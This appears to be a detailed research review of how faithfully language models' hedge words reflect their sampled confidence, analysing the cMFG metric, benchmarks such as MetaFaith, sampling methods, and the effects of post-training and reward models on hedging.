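People largely agree on what probability "about even" conveys, but not on "we believe", where the middle half of readers' estimates spans 0.2. If a model's confidence is 0.7 and it says "probably", the median reader will take it to mean 0.7. About a quarter of readers will put its confidence above 0.75, and another quarter will put it below 0.6. Different wording might work better for those readers but would work worse for others.

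The survey is also small. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, point out that it covers only 18 set phrases and a little over 120 respondents, while models hedge in many other ways ("if memory serves", "my best guess is"). They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and sampled 10,000 of these. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then gave each one five ratings, from 0 to 100, for how confident it sounded.

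Screening reduced the 50,000 ratings to 12,762. Tao and colleagues identified workers who reliably followed the instructions, then discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' average for its level. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and 988 of those sentences came from the "moderate" level. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, since some workers gave 100 to outright refusals. But the rule also removes ratings from honest readers who interpreted a phrase unusually, so the benchmark understates how much people disagree. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe".

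On this benchmark, GPT-5 had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 17 points out of 100 with Yona and colleagues' prompt, and about 14 with a plain request for a confidence score. A small model trained on human ratings had an error of about 7. Some of its advantage may come from learning the screening rule, because its training ratings were screened with the same rule.

In one of their examples, five workers rated a flat statement about where two people first met between 70 and 85, with an average of 78. The judge prompts treat a flat statement as fully certain and give it a decisiveness of 1. If readers generally gave flat statements a decisiveness of 0.78, a model that never hedges would have a cMFG of about 0.67 instead of the usual baseline of 0.5. A single sentence can't establish that, and the workers' instructions used "There's no doubt" as the example of a 100, which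 may have lowered their ratings. Still, the example suggests that researchers should measure the decisiveness of a flat answer instead of assuming it.

### What counts as agreement?

Judges make few errors when they compare short answers. Yona and colleagues used their own labels to calculate confidence for 100 examples, and their scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's. For the 2026 study, two people labeled 300 examples from three question sets, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts matched theirs 98% of the time. Most of the uncertainty about confidence scores therefore comes from the rules that researchers give the judge.

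Under Yona and colleagues' rule, any sample that doesn't contradict the answer counts in its favor, even a refusal that tells the user to try Google. Liu and colleagues give half credit when the judge's verdict is unclear. A stricter rule would count only samples that state the same thing as the answer. The table applies the three rules to the engraver example, assuming that the judge finds refusals and omissions unclear.

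| What the 20 samples contain | No contradiction | Half credit if unclear | Same claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 give 1871, 8 give other years | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 12 give 1871, 8 say "I don't know" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 say she trained as a goldsmith, 16 don't mention her training | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The rules agree when every sample gives a year, but they diverge when some samples omit it, and such omissions are common in longer replies. An invented detail that appears in only one reply will seldom conflict with the others, so Yona and colleagues' rule would make the model look certain of it. The strict rule can make a model look uncertain of a fact it is confident about, because the model may leave that fact out of some replies. Half credit is a compromise, but it may rarely be given because Liu and colleagues' prompt restricts the judge to answering yes or no.

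Wording is also harder to rate in replies with several claims. Both prompts split an answer that offers two alternatives into two assertions. Under Yona and colleagues' scheme, "She was born in 1871 or 1873" would get a decisiveness of 0.5 for each year. The samples give 1871 a confidence of 0.6 and 1873 a confidence of 0.25, so the answer's faithfulness is 0.83, although the sentence as a whole makes one claim, which 17 of the 20 samples support. For longer replies, Liu and colleagues describe decisiveness as a rating of each assertion in one place and of each response in another. If a reply hedges only one of its claims, a single rating for the whole response would spread that doubt over all of them.

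### How many samples, and how to draw them

Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found little benefit from more than 20 samples and say that 10 is generally enough. Tao and colleagues used 10 samples to estimate uncertainty for their training data. If a model gives 1871 in 60% of its answers, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 samples and 0.15 with 10.

This error lowers the highest score a model can get in practice. Suppose a model's wording always matches the true share, and that share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The estimated confidence will still be off by about 0.07 on average with 20 samples and 0.10 with 10, so the model's faithfulness would be about 0.93 or 0.90 instead of 1. Ten samples are probably enough to show that a model rarely hedges its guesses, but studies that compare good methods need to use the same number of samples.

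How researchers draw the samples can matter more. Yona and colleagues sampled answers independently, so an answer turns up about as often as its probability implies. Liu and colleagues report using beam search with a beam size of 20. In its standard form, this method extends the 20 most probable partial answers at each step and returns 20 different texts, so each text appears once, however probable it is.

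Suppose a model replies with a bare year and gives 1871 a probability of 0.9. About 18 of 20 independent samples would be 1871. Standard beam search would return 20 different years, only one of them 1871, so the confidence would be 0.05. If the model replies in full sentences, the 20 texts may be slight rewordings of the same answer, and the confidence could be 1 even if the model would often give another year. Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to 1, so they may have used a randomized version of beam search. Comparing their confidence values with those from independent samples is risky without knowing which version they used.

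### Measures that do not use agreement

Liu and colleagues tested five alternatives to sample agreement for estimating a model's confidence on PopQA. Sequence probability is the probability the model gives the whole answer, calculated token by token. P(True) is the probability that the model, shown its own answer, labels it true. The other three methods have the model state its confidence as a number for one answer, for each of four guesses, or for 20 sampled answers, whose numbers the researchers then combine. The table shows the cMFG scores without an instruction to hedge, next to those from the main experiments, which used sample agreement.

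| Model | Sample agreement | Sequence probability | P(True) | Stated, one answer | Stated, four guesses | Stated, 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

The choice of confidence measure can change a model's score by more than 0.5. Liu and colleagues conclude that the alternative measures align poorly with the models' wording, but the table doesn't show that. They also found that models given no instruction to hedge often answered with a decisiveness near 1 throughout. Such answers score about 0.5 on cMFG under any measure of confidence if the confidence values fill all ten bins. Much lower scores are probably caused by empty bins, as the HaluEval scores are.

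The sequence-probability column may have another problem. The paper's formula is one minus the probability of the answer, which is high when the model is unsure. If Liu and colleagues used that number directly as confidence, the scale was reversed. A fairer comparison would need replies that contain hedges and a score that does not depend on empty bins.

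## Do models hedge when their sampled answers disagree?

Mostly they don't. Unless asked to hedge, the models in these studies stated nearly every answer flatly, whether or not their sampled answers conflicted. When asked, they hedged more, but the hedges were only slightly more common on answers a model would change if asked again than on answers it would repeat.

### The first test

Yona and colleagues tested five models in 2024: Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used PopQA, whose obscure subjects should produce many guesses, and Natural Questions, which contains real users' queries. Each model answered under four instructions. The first asked only for a one-sentence answer. The second also told the model to be less specific if it was unsure of the details, and the third told it to hedge if it was uncertain. The fourth repeated the request to hedge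 and added four examples, showing two unhedged answers to questions the model answered consistently and two hedged answers to questions it answered inconsistently. The table gives the lowest and highest cMFG among the five models.

| Instruction | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.54 to 0.57 |
| Be less specific if unsure | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.59 |
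| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.52 to 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.57 |

Under the plain instruction, none of the models hedged, so the first row shows the score for flat wording. Asking for less specific answers did not raise the scores, but cMFG could hardly have registered an improvement. A model that answers "the 1870s" instead of "1871" answers more consistently, which moves the reply into a higher confidence bin, but flat wording still scores about 0.5 overall. The plain average, MFG, would have risen.

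Asking Gemini Ultra to hedge raised its PopQA score from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the study. Adding the worked examples to the request lowered that score to 0.53. With the request alone, the model reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. GPT-4's PopQA score instead rose with the examples, from 0.58 with the request alone to 0.63. Gemini Nano never scored above 0.54.

Even the 0.70 score is no better than constant mild hedging would get, so it matters whether the models hedged the answers they were uncertain about. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations of model, instruction and dataset, and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers that their samples supported and stated others without hedging even though their samples contradicted them.

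Unhedged guesses matter because readers take plain statements as a sign of confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with the opening words of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that opened with an expression of certainty. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

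In a second experiment, participants also learned after each of 50 questions whether the system had been right. When its wording was a reliable guide throughout, 97% of their decisions were correct. For another group, the system worded five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 questions. That group made 76% of decisions correctly in the unreliable rounds and 86% in the reliable ones. A third group, which saw five needlessly hedged right answers, scored 66% in the unreliable rounds but recovered to 98%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that confidently worded errors do more lasting damage to people's decisions than needless hedging does.

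### A wider benchmark

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. The questions covered trivia, mathematics, science exams and reading comprehension, and some had no answer. Each model answered without any request to hedge and with each of four short requests. These were to hedge if and only if it was uncertain, to follow its "genuine" confidence, to convey confidence as a human would, and to rely on its own perception.

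The table gives average cMFG over the ten datasets for 11 of the models. The last column uses whichever of the five conditions scored best on each dataset.

| Model | No request | "Hedge if uncertain" | Best for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
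| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| OLMo2-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| OLMo2-13B-Instruct | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Tulu3-8B | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Tulu3-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Across all 16 models, the averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best request. The second range is biased upward because Liu and colleagues chose the best request using the same scores they reported. With the single instruction to hedge if uncertain, the averages ranged from 0.39 to 0.60.

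Liu and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request matters little, and on average the four wordings did about equally well. But for some models the differences were large. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored 0.13 when told to hedge if uncertain and 0.64 when told to express confidence as a human would. A score of 0.13 is below the minimum possible when replies fill all ten bins, so much of the difference probably comes from empty bins.

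In the benchmark, models hedged too little far more often than too much. When they weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when their sampled answers disagreed widely. Asking them to do so lowered it, but they still sounded more certain than their samples warranted, especially on the replies where decisiveness and sample agreement were furthest apart.

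When GPT-4o-Mini was told to hedge if uncertain and asked who produced the film *Yuva*, it wrongly named A.R. Rahman without hedging, although only 40% of its sampled answers were consistent with that. Other samples named Gauri Khan, Subhash Ghai or Ram Gopal Varma. Several named Mani Ratnam, a correct answer, and two of those answers included a hedge. The model's hedging matched its confidence better when it was asked for the screenwriter of *Partner*. It answered "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", which the judge gave a decisiveness of 0.25, not far above the model's confidence of 0.10.

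Liu and colleagues correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence. The rank correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.65, and for 14 of the 16 models they could easily have arisen by chance. The exceptions were the base model Llama3.1-8B, at 0.65, and an early version of Tulu3-8B, at 0.40.

These correlations between dataset averages may understate the link between decisiveness and confidence. Their p-values imply roughly 50 data points per model, which suggests that the calculation used one point for each combination of ten datasets and five prompts. If so, changing the prompt would shift decisiveness without shifting confidence much, and this scatter could hide a moderate link.

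### Size, difficulty and accuracy

Larger models did not hedge much more faithfully. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has 48 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but its best-request average was only 0.03 higher. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu3 scored lower than the 8-billion one. Liu and colleagues also found that proprietary models tended to do better than open ones. Their results support this for Gemini 2.0 Flash when HaluEval, the dataset on which it always scored zero, is excluded. GPT-4o-Mini scored lower than most of the open models with or without HaluEval.

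Harder questions did not produce lower scores either. Models scored about the same on SimpleQA, whose developers selected short factual questions that GPT-4 got wrong, as on SelfAware, a much easier set. This follows from the design of cMFG, which is meant to remove the effect of how often a model is unsure. Users still get more unhedged guesses on harder questions, though.

For 11 of the 16 models, cMFG was lower where accuracy was higher, and the relation was statistically significant for six of them (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-Mini and the four versions of Tulu3). A model that is usually right also tends to repeat its answers, which leaves the low-confidence bins thin or empty and makes the score erratic. This is a likelier explanation than knowing more making a model's hedges worse. The Tulu3 models scored lowest on multiple-choice questions, where thin or empty bins are most likely. Two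 of the Qwen2.5 models showed the opposite relation.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 800 scores, one for each combination of model, dataset and prompt. Accuracy, size, model family, type of training, dataset and prompt together explained about 37% of the variation in the scores. Accuracy had a slight negative effect and size a slight positive one.

### Asking a model to rate its own answer

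A model that hedges badly might still answer usefully when asked directly how certain it is. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Confidence Under the Hood* on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They defined a model's internal confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option, divided by the total for all the options. When the answer is a single letter, this is the share of samples that would choose the same option at a temperature of 1, so it approximates intrinsic confidence without sampling.

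Kumar and colleagues then showed the model the question, the options and the answer, which they attributed to "a language model", and asked how certain it was that the answer was right. The model chose from six levels, which they converted to numbers from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain". Their correlations compare individual questions, unlike those in *MetaFaith*.

GPT-4 did best, with rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.47 across the five datasets. Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, had correlations from 0.25 to 0.40. An earlier version without that training, text-davinci-002, reached only 0.13 to 0.19, and text-davinci-001 was close to zero on every dataset. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, did not do consistently better than chance.

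GPT-4's stated certainty was therefore a real but limited indicator of its internal confidence. Asked where one would worry about finding a cavity, it gave "teeth" a probability of 0.69 but said it was very certain. Asked where "you" met your best friend since kindergarten, it gave "school" a probability of 0.99 but put its certainty at 0.2. Doubt is reasonable in the second case, since nobody could know the answer from the question alone. The ratings seem to partly reflect how well an answer fits the question, which a model could judge equally well for another model's answer.

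The method also gives the model more help than a user normally would. The model gets a list of the alternatives and rates its certainty in a separate step, on a scale it is given. A model might therefore do well on this test and still state its guesses without hedging in conversation.

### Why do models sound so sure?

One explanation is the text that models learn from. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that base models, which are trained only to predict text, rarely express doubt because internet text is mostly written with authority. Encyclopedias and news reports state facts, and writers who don't know a fact tend to leave it out. A model that imitates such text will state a birth year flatly even if its probabilities are split among several years.

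There is some evidence that post-training makes this problem worse. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. With the plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of certainty or doubt. When a prompt asked for such markers, about 65% of answers contained them. Across all prompts except the plain one, 20% of answers contained expressions of certainty and 14% contained hedges. The wording was somewhat informative, since 53% of the answers worded with certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones and the 25% expected from guessing.

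Zhou and colleagues then compared models at different stages of training. When asked for markers, the base versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 and a GPT-3 model trained only on example answers produced more hedges than expressions of certainty. The pattern reversed after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer, though the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model still hedged more than it expressed certainty.

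RLHF usually relies on a separate reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of texts and then scores new answers during training. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. On average, it gave plain answers a score of 4.03, answers with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged answers −1.86. A model trained to maximize these scores would learn to drop both hedges and expressions of certainty, which fits the 5% figure better than a preference for confident phrases would.

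The preference data behind that reward model showed a much milder bias. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. When Zhou and colleagues compared texts in pairs, raters chose hedged ones 9% less often than plain ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters did not particularly favor confident language.

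The reward model penalizes hedges heavily, although the bias against them in the data is mild. The difference between two reward model scores is normally the log-odds that a rater would prefer one text to the other, so the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged answers means that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The capital-city questions may explain part of the discrepancy, because they have short, definite answers and a rater who knows the capital has good reason to prefer a reply without a hedge.

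It is also unclear how much the raters disliked the hedges themselves. Zhou and colleagues did not compare texts that differed only in the hedge, and hedged texts may be worse in other ways. If models hedge more often when they are wrong, raters who prefer correct answers will reject hedged ones more often, even if they have no bias against hedging. One of the four datasets was also partly synthetic, as its name indicates, so its choices may not reflect human taste. Still, training can teach a model to stop hedging even without biased raters, as long as hedged text gets a lower reward on average.

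### What changes between a base model and a finished assistant?

One group of models in *MetaFaith* shares a base, Meta's Llama3.1-8B, which allows a comparison of post-training stages. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu3-8B from this base in three steps. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. Meta built its own assistant, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from the same base by a different route. The last column gives the rank correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence.

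| Model | cMFG, no request | cMFG, "hedge if uncertain" | cMFG, best for each dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B (base) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Tulu3-8B after SFT | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Tulu3-8B after DPO | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu3-8B, finished | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.09 |

Scores rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and 0.55 across the Tulu3 stages, and Liu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow requests to hedge. The differences are too small to be strong evidence for this, and they appear only when the researcher picks the best prompt for each dataset. With the single instruction to hedge if uncertain, the finished model scored lowest of the three, and with no request it was again slightly behind. Its gains over the SFT version came mainly from mathematics,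 science exams and reading comprehension, and on PopQA, where hedging matters most, it scored lower (0.54 against 0.58).

However, the base model's wording correlated with its confidence more strongly than any other model's in the study, at least across datasets, and the correlation disappeared after preference training. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct had a higher cMFG than its base model but no correlation. We would expect this if post-training teaches a model to hedge more on request but not where to hedge. But the pooled correlations are noisy, and the other base model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, had a correlation of only 0.14, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

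Kumar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since stated certainty correlated more strongly with internal confidence in the later GPT-3 models. However, these models differed in more than their post-training. Kumar and colleagues treated text-davinci-001 as the original GPT-3, while Zhou and colleagues used an older model, davinci, as the base. The near-zero correlation for text-davinci-001 may also mean only that the model was poor at using a six-level scale. Post-training could well make a model better at answering direct questions about its certainty but less likely to mention doubt unasked.

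Post-training may also change the uncertainty itself. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that pretrained models have fairly good information about their own uncertainty, and that standard post-training methods degrade it by concentrating probability on a few favored answers. Suppose a base model gives the engraver's birth year as 1871 in 12 of 20 samples, and the assistant built from it does in 19. Post-training added no information about the engraver, but the faithfulness of "She was born in 1871" rises from 0.60 to 0.95.

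Narrower sampling can therefore make a model look more faithful without any change in its wording or knowledge. The change would mostly not appear in cMFG, except as fewer replies in the low-confidence bins. The evidence Yona and colleagues cite comes largely from studies of accuracy calibration. A direct test would be to sample several answers to each question before and after post-training, then compare how often each model's answers agree with one another.

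### Newer models

In the same paper, from May 2026, Yona and colleagues report that current leading models have a cMFG of 0.5 to 0.7, which they interpret as wording and confidence being only weakly aligned. But wording that ignores confidence can score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75, so these scores could also mean there is no alignment.

The newest models with published faithfulness scores appear to be the three that Liu and colleagues used as comparisons in their June 2026 paper on reinforcement learning. Averaged over ten datasets, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61. All three were given a prompt from *MetaFaith*, so the scores don't show how they word answers without it. Even with the prompt, GPT-5 scored only 0.50 on PopQA and 0.52 on SimpleQA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.62 and 0.70. All three models also reason before they answer, and Gani and colleagues studied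 the effect of such reasoning separately.

Liu and colleagues label these scores cMFG*, the variant that covers only the range of confidence a model uses, but some scores in the table may come from the older cMFG. Their ten scores for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct match the best-request cMFG scores in *MetaFaith* to two decimal places, and their ten scores for the same model with the special prompt also match the ones reported there. Two different formulas would be unlikely to agree on all twenty. The table also gives Qwen3-8B a score of 0.07 on a set of science questions, which looks more like the effect of empty bins than a measure of wording. Comparing the 2026 scores with earlier ones is therefore unsafe, as is treating the difference between GPT-5 and an 8-billion-parameter model as a difference in hedging.

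*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* also covers GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found that their hedge words did not distinguish well between levels of confidence, even when interpreted according to each model's own usage.

*Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models at the end of May 2026. The prompt told them to answer accurately and concisely but did not ask them to hedge. The published rates imply that they hedged about 14% of their answers to fully specified questions, whereas the five models of 2024 had hedged none. The questions and models differ, but some current models evidently do hedge unasked. Hedging varied even between models from the same developer. Google's Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and its Gemma 3 27B left 81%. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. The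 researchers' registered plan included asking each question repeatedly, which could have shown whether models hedged more when their sampled answers disagreed, but they did not run that test.

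## Do models use hedge words consistently by their own standard?

Models are only partly consistent in how they use hedge words. They tend to hedge answers they would repeat less often, but their choice of hedge is a poor guide to how often they would repeat the answer. They can also use the same word at very different levels of confidence on different kinds of question.

Scores such as cMFG are based on how a typical human reader would interpret hedges, so a model can score badly even if it hedges consistently by its own standard. For example, a model might say "perhaps" only when 18 of its 20 samples agree, and "probably" only when 12 do. A reader who knew this could tell from the hedge exactly how many samples agreed.

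*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) gave each hedge a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that contained it, for seven models on seven datasets. A hedge's value on one part of a dataset differed from its accuracy on the rest by about 8 percentage points on average. When the value came from a different dataset, the average difference was about 18 points.

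Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found some support for the objection. They compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 hedges and used them to predict which of a model's answers were right. For GPT-4o on a set of school math problems, the AUROC was 0.41, worse than chance. When they instead estimated each hedge's value from GPT-4o's own record of right and wrong answers, the AUROC rose to about 0.6. GPT-4o's hedges therefore carried a little information about correctness that the human probabilities did not capture.

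### Averaging confidence for each hedge

Both of those studies measured hedges against correctness. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used the model's sampled answers instead. They define a hedge's marker internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, on a given set of questions:

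marker internal confidence = (1/S) × Σ confidence(s),

where the sum runs over the S sentences that contain the hedge. No human reading of the hedge enters the calculation. Sentences without a hedge form a group of their own, "no hedge", which has an average like any other marker.

In the following invented example, a model says "probably" in five sentences about minor artists and five about school science.

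| Questions | Confidence in each "probably" sentence | Marker internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor artists | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.68 |
| School science | 0.6, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.92 |

Four of the study's seven measures matter most here:

- **Within-task error** is the average gap between a hedge's marker internal confidence and the model's confidence in new sentences of the same kind that contain the hedge. If new questions about artists gave the same five confidences, the error would be (4 × 0.08 + 0.32)/5 = 0.13.
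- **Cross-task error** applies the average from one dataset to another. Using 0.68 to predict the confidence of the science sentences gives an error of (0.08 + 4 × 0.32)/5 = 0.27.
- **Spread among markers** is the standard deviation of the hedges' averages on one dataset, divided by their mean. It is 0 if every hedge has the same average and about 0.58 if the averages are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.
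- **Ranking stability** is the rank correlation between the order of the hedges on one dataset and their order on another, averaged over pairs of datasets.

### Results for 13 models

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets covering trivia, science, commonsense reasoning and other tasks. They told the models to hedge precisely and use at most one hedge per sentence, then used a judge model to extract the hedges. They analyzed only hedges that a model used at least ten times on a task.

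| Model | Within-task error | Cross-task error | Spread among markers | Ranking stability | Ranking stability without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
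| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Every model had a larger error across tasks than within them. GPT-5's cross-task error of 0.26 is large, because guessing 0.5 for every sentence would give an error of 0.25 if confidence were evenly distributed from 0 to 1.

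The small within-task errors don't show that the hedges are informative. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its confidence is always close to 1 and the error will be small whatever words it uses. The study does not report a useful baseline, the error from ignoring the hedges and predicting the dataset's average confidence for every sentence.

The spread among markers was at most 0.29, about half of what evenly spaced hedges would produce. Liu and Cohan argue that a lack of variety in confidence can't explain this, because the models' confidence on each task generally ranged from 0 to 1. But a few unstable answers are enough to produce that range. If most of a model's answers have a confidence near 1, most of its hedges will too. This may be why the two newest Gemini models have the smallest errors and the narrowest spread.

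Larger models were more consistent in some families. Cross-task error fell from 0.26 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.13 in the largest, but the spread among markers also shrank, from 0.24 to 0.17. GPT-5 had the same cross-task error as GPT-5 Nano.

The study gives fuller figures for Qwen3-32B. This table shows the marker internal confidence of five of its hedges on six of the datasets.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | AmbigNQ | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
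|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| "Apparently" | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| "Might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The kind of question usually matters more than the choice of hedge word. The average for "probably" is 0.38 higher on SciQ's science questions than on SimpleQA's difficult factual ones, while the median gap between "probably" and "possibly" across all 11 datasets is only 0.09. On average, answers that Qwen3-32B marks as "possibly" true on SciQ are more stable than those it marks as "probably" true on PopQA.

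Confidence also varies widely around these averages from sentence to sentence. On PopQA, the standard deviation of confidence for "probably" was 0.18, larger than the 0.16 gap between the averages for "probably" and "possibly". A reader who knew both averages would still often misjudge which of two hedged answers was more stable.

### Is it the hedge, or just its presence?

Much of the apparent consistency in how models order their hedges seems to depend on including "no hedge" in the ranking. With it included, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or higher for 11 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.77. When Liu and Cohan left it out, the correlation fell for all but two models, and the median fell to 0.39. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it dropped from 0.86 to 0.39, and for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27.

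One item that holds the same place in two short rankings can raise the correlation between them considerably. Suppose "no hedge" ranks first on two datasets, and three hedges rank below it in exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation is 0.2 with "no hedge" and −1 without it. The high scores in the full results therefore mostly reflect the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, which is fairly stable, while the order of the hedges is not.

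A user can thus learn something from whether a model hedges, but less from whether it says "likely" or "apparently". Even the presence of a hedge can mislead. On SciQ, GPT-5's average confidence was higher for sentences with "most likely" (0.81) than for unhedged sentences (0.74).

Some broader distinctions between hedges seem to hold. Qwen3-32B's average confidence was higher for "probably" than for "possibly" on all 11 datasets, so the low overall correlation probably comes from hedges that are closer in meaning or rarer. GPT-5 also distinguished open doubt from mild hedging on PopQA, where its average confidence was 0.26 for "not completely sure" and 0.81 for "likely".

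### High-confidence hedges and metacognitive prompts

Liu and Cohan also compared the two ways of interpreting a hedge by measuring, for each marker, the average gap between the model's confidence and the decisiveness the judge assigned to its wording. The gap tended to be larger for markers with higher internal confidence. Low-faithfulness replies also clustered at markers with internal confidence between 0.5 and 1. They conclude that these high-confidence markers are the main source of unfaithful wording, and suggest that models may use them automatically, regardless of how uncertain they are.

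"High-confidence" here refers to the consistency of the model's samples, not to how its wording sounds. The judge's average decisiveness for "probably" is 0.68, close to Qwen3-32B's confidence when it uses the word on PopQA (0.66) but far below its confidence on SciQ (0.96), so the model hedges too much on SciQ. The prompt may well be responsible, since it told models to provide only their "hedged answer", which encourages a hedge even on answers they would always repeat. Models given such instructions can fail in the opposite way from the unprompted models that state guesses flatly.

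The researchers then gave four models a metacognitive prompt, which tells a model that it is highly aware of its own confidence. Such prompts had raised faithfulness scores based on how people read the hedges. But measured by how the models themselves used them, the hedges became harder to tell apart.

| Model | Spread, standard prompt | Spread, metacognitive prompt | Ranking stability, standard | Ranking stability, metacognitive |
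|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
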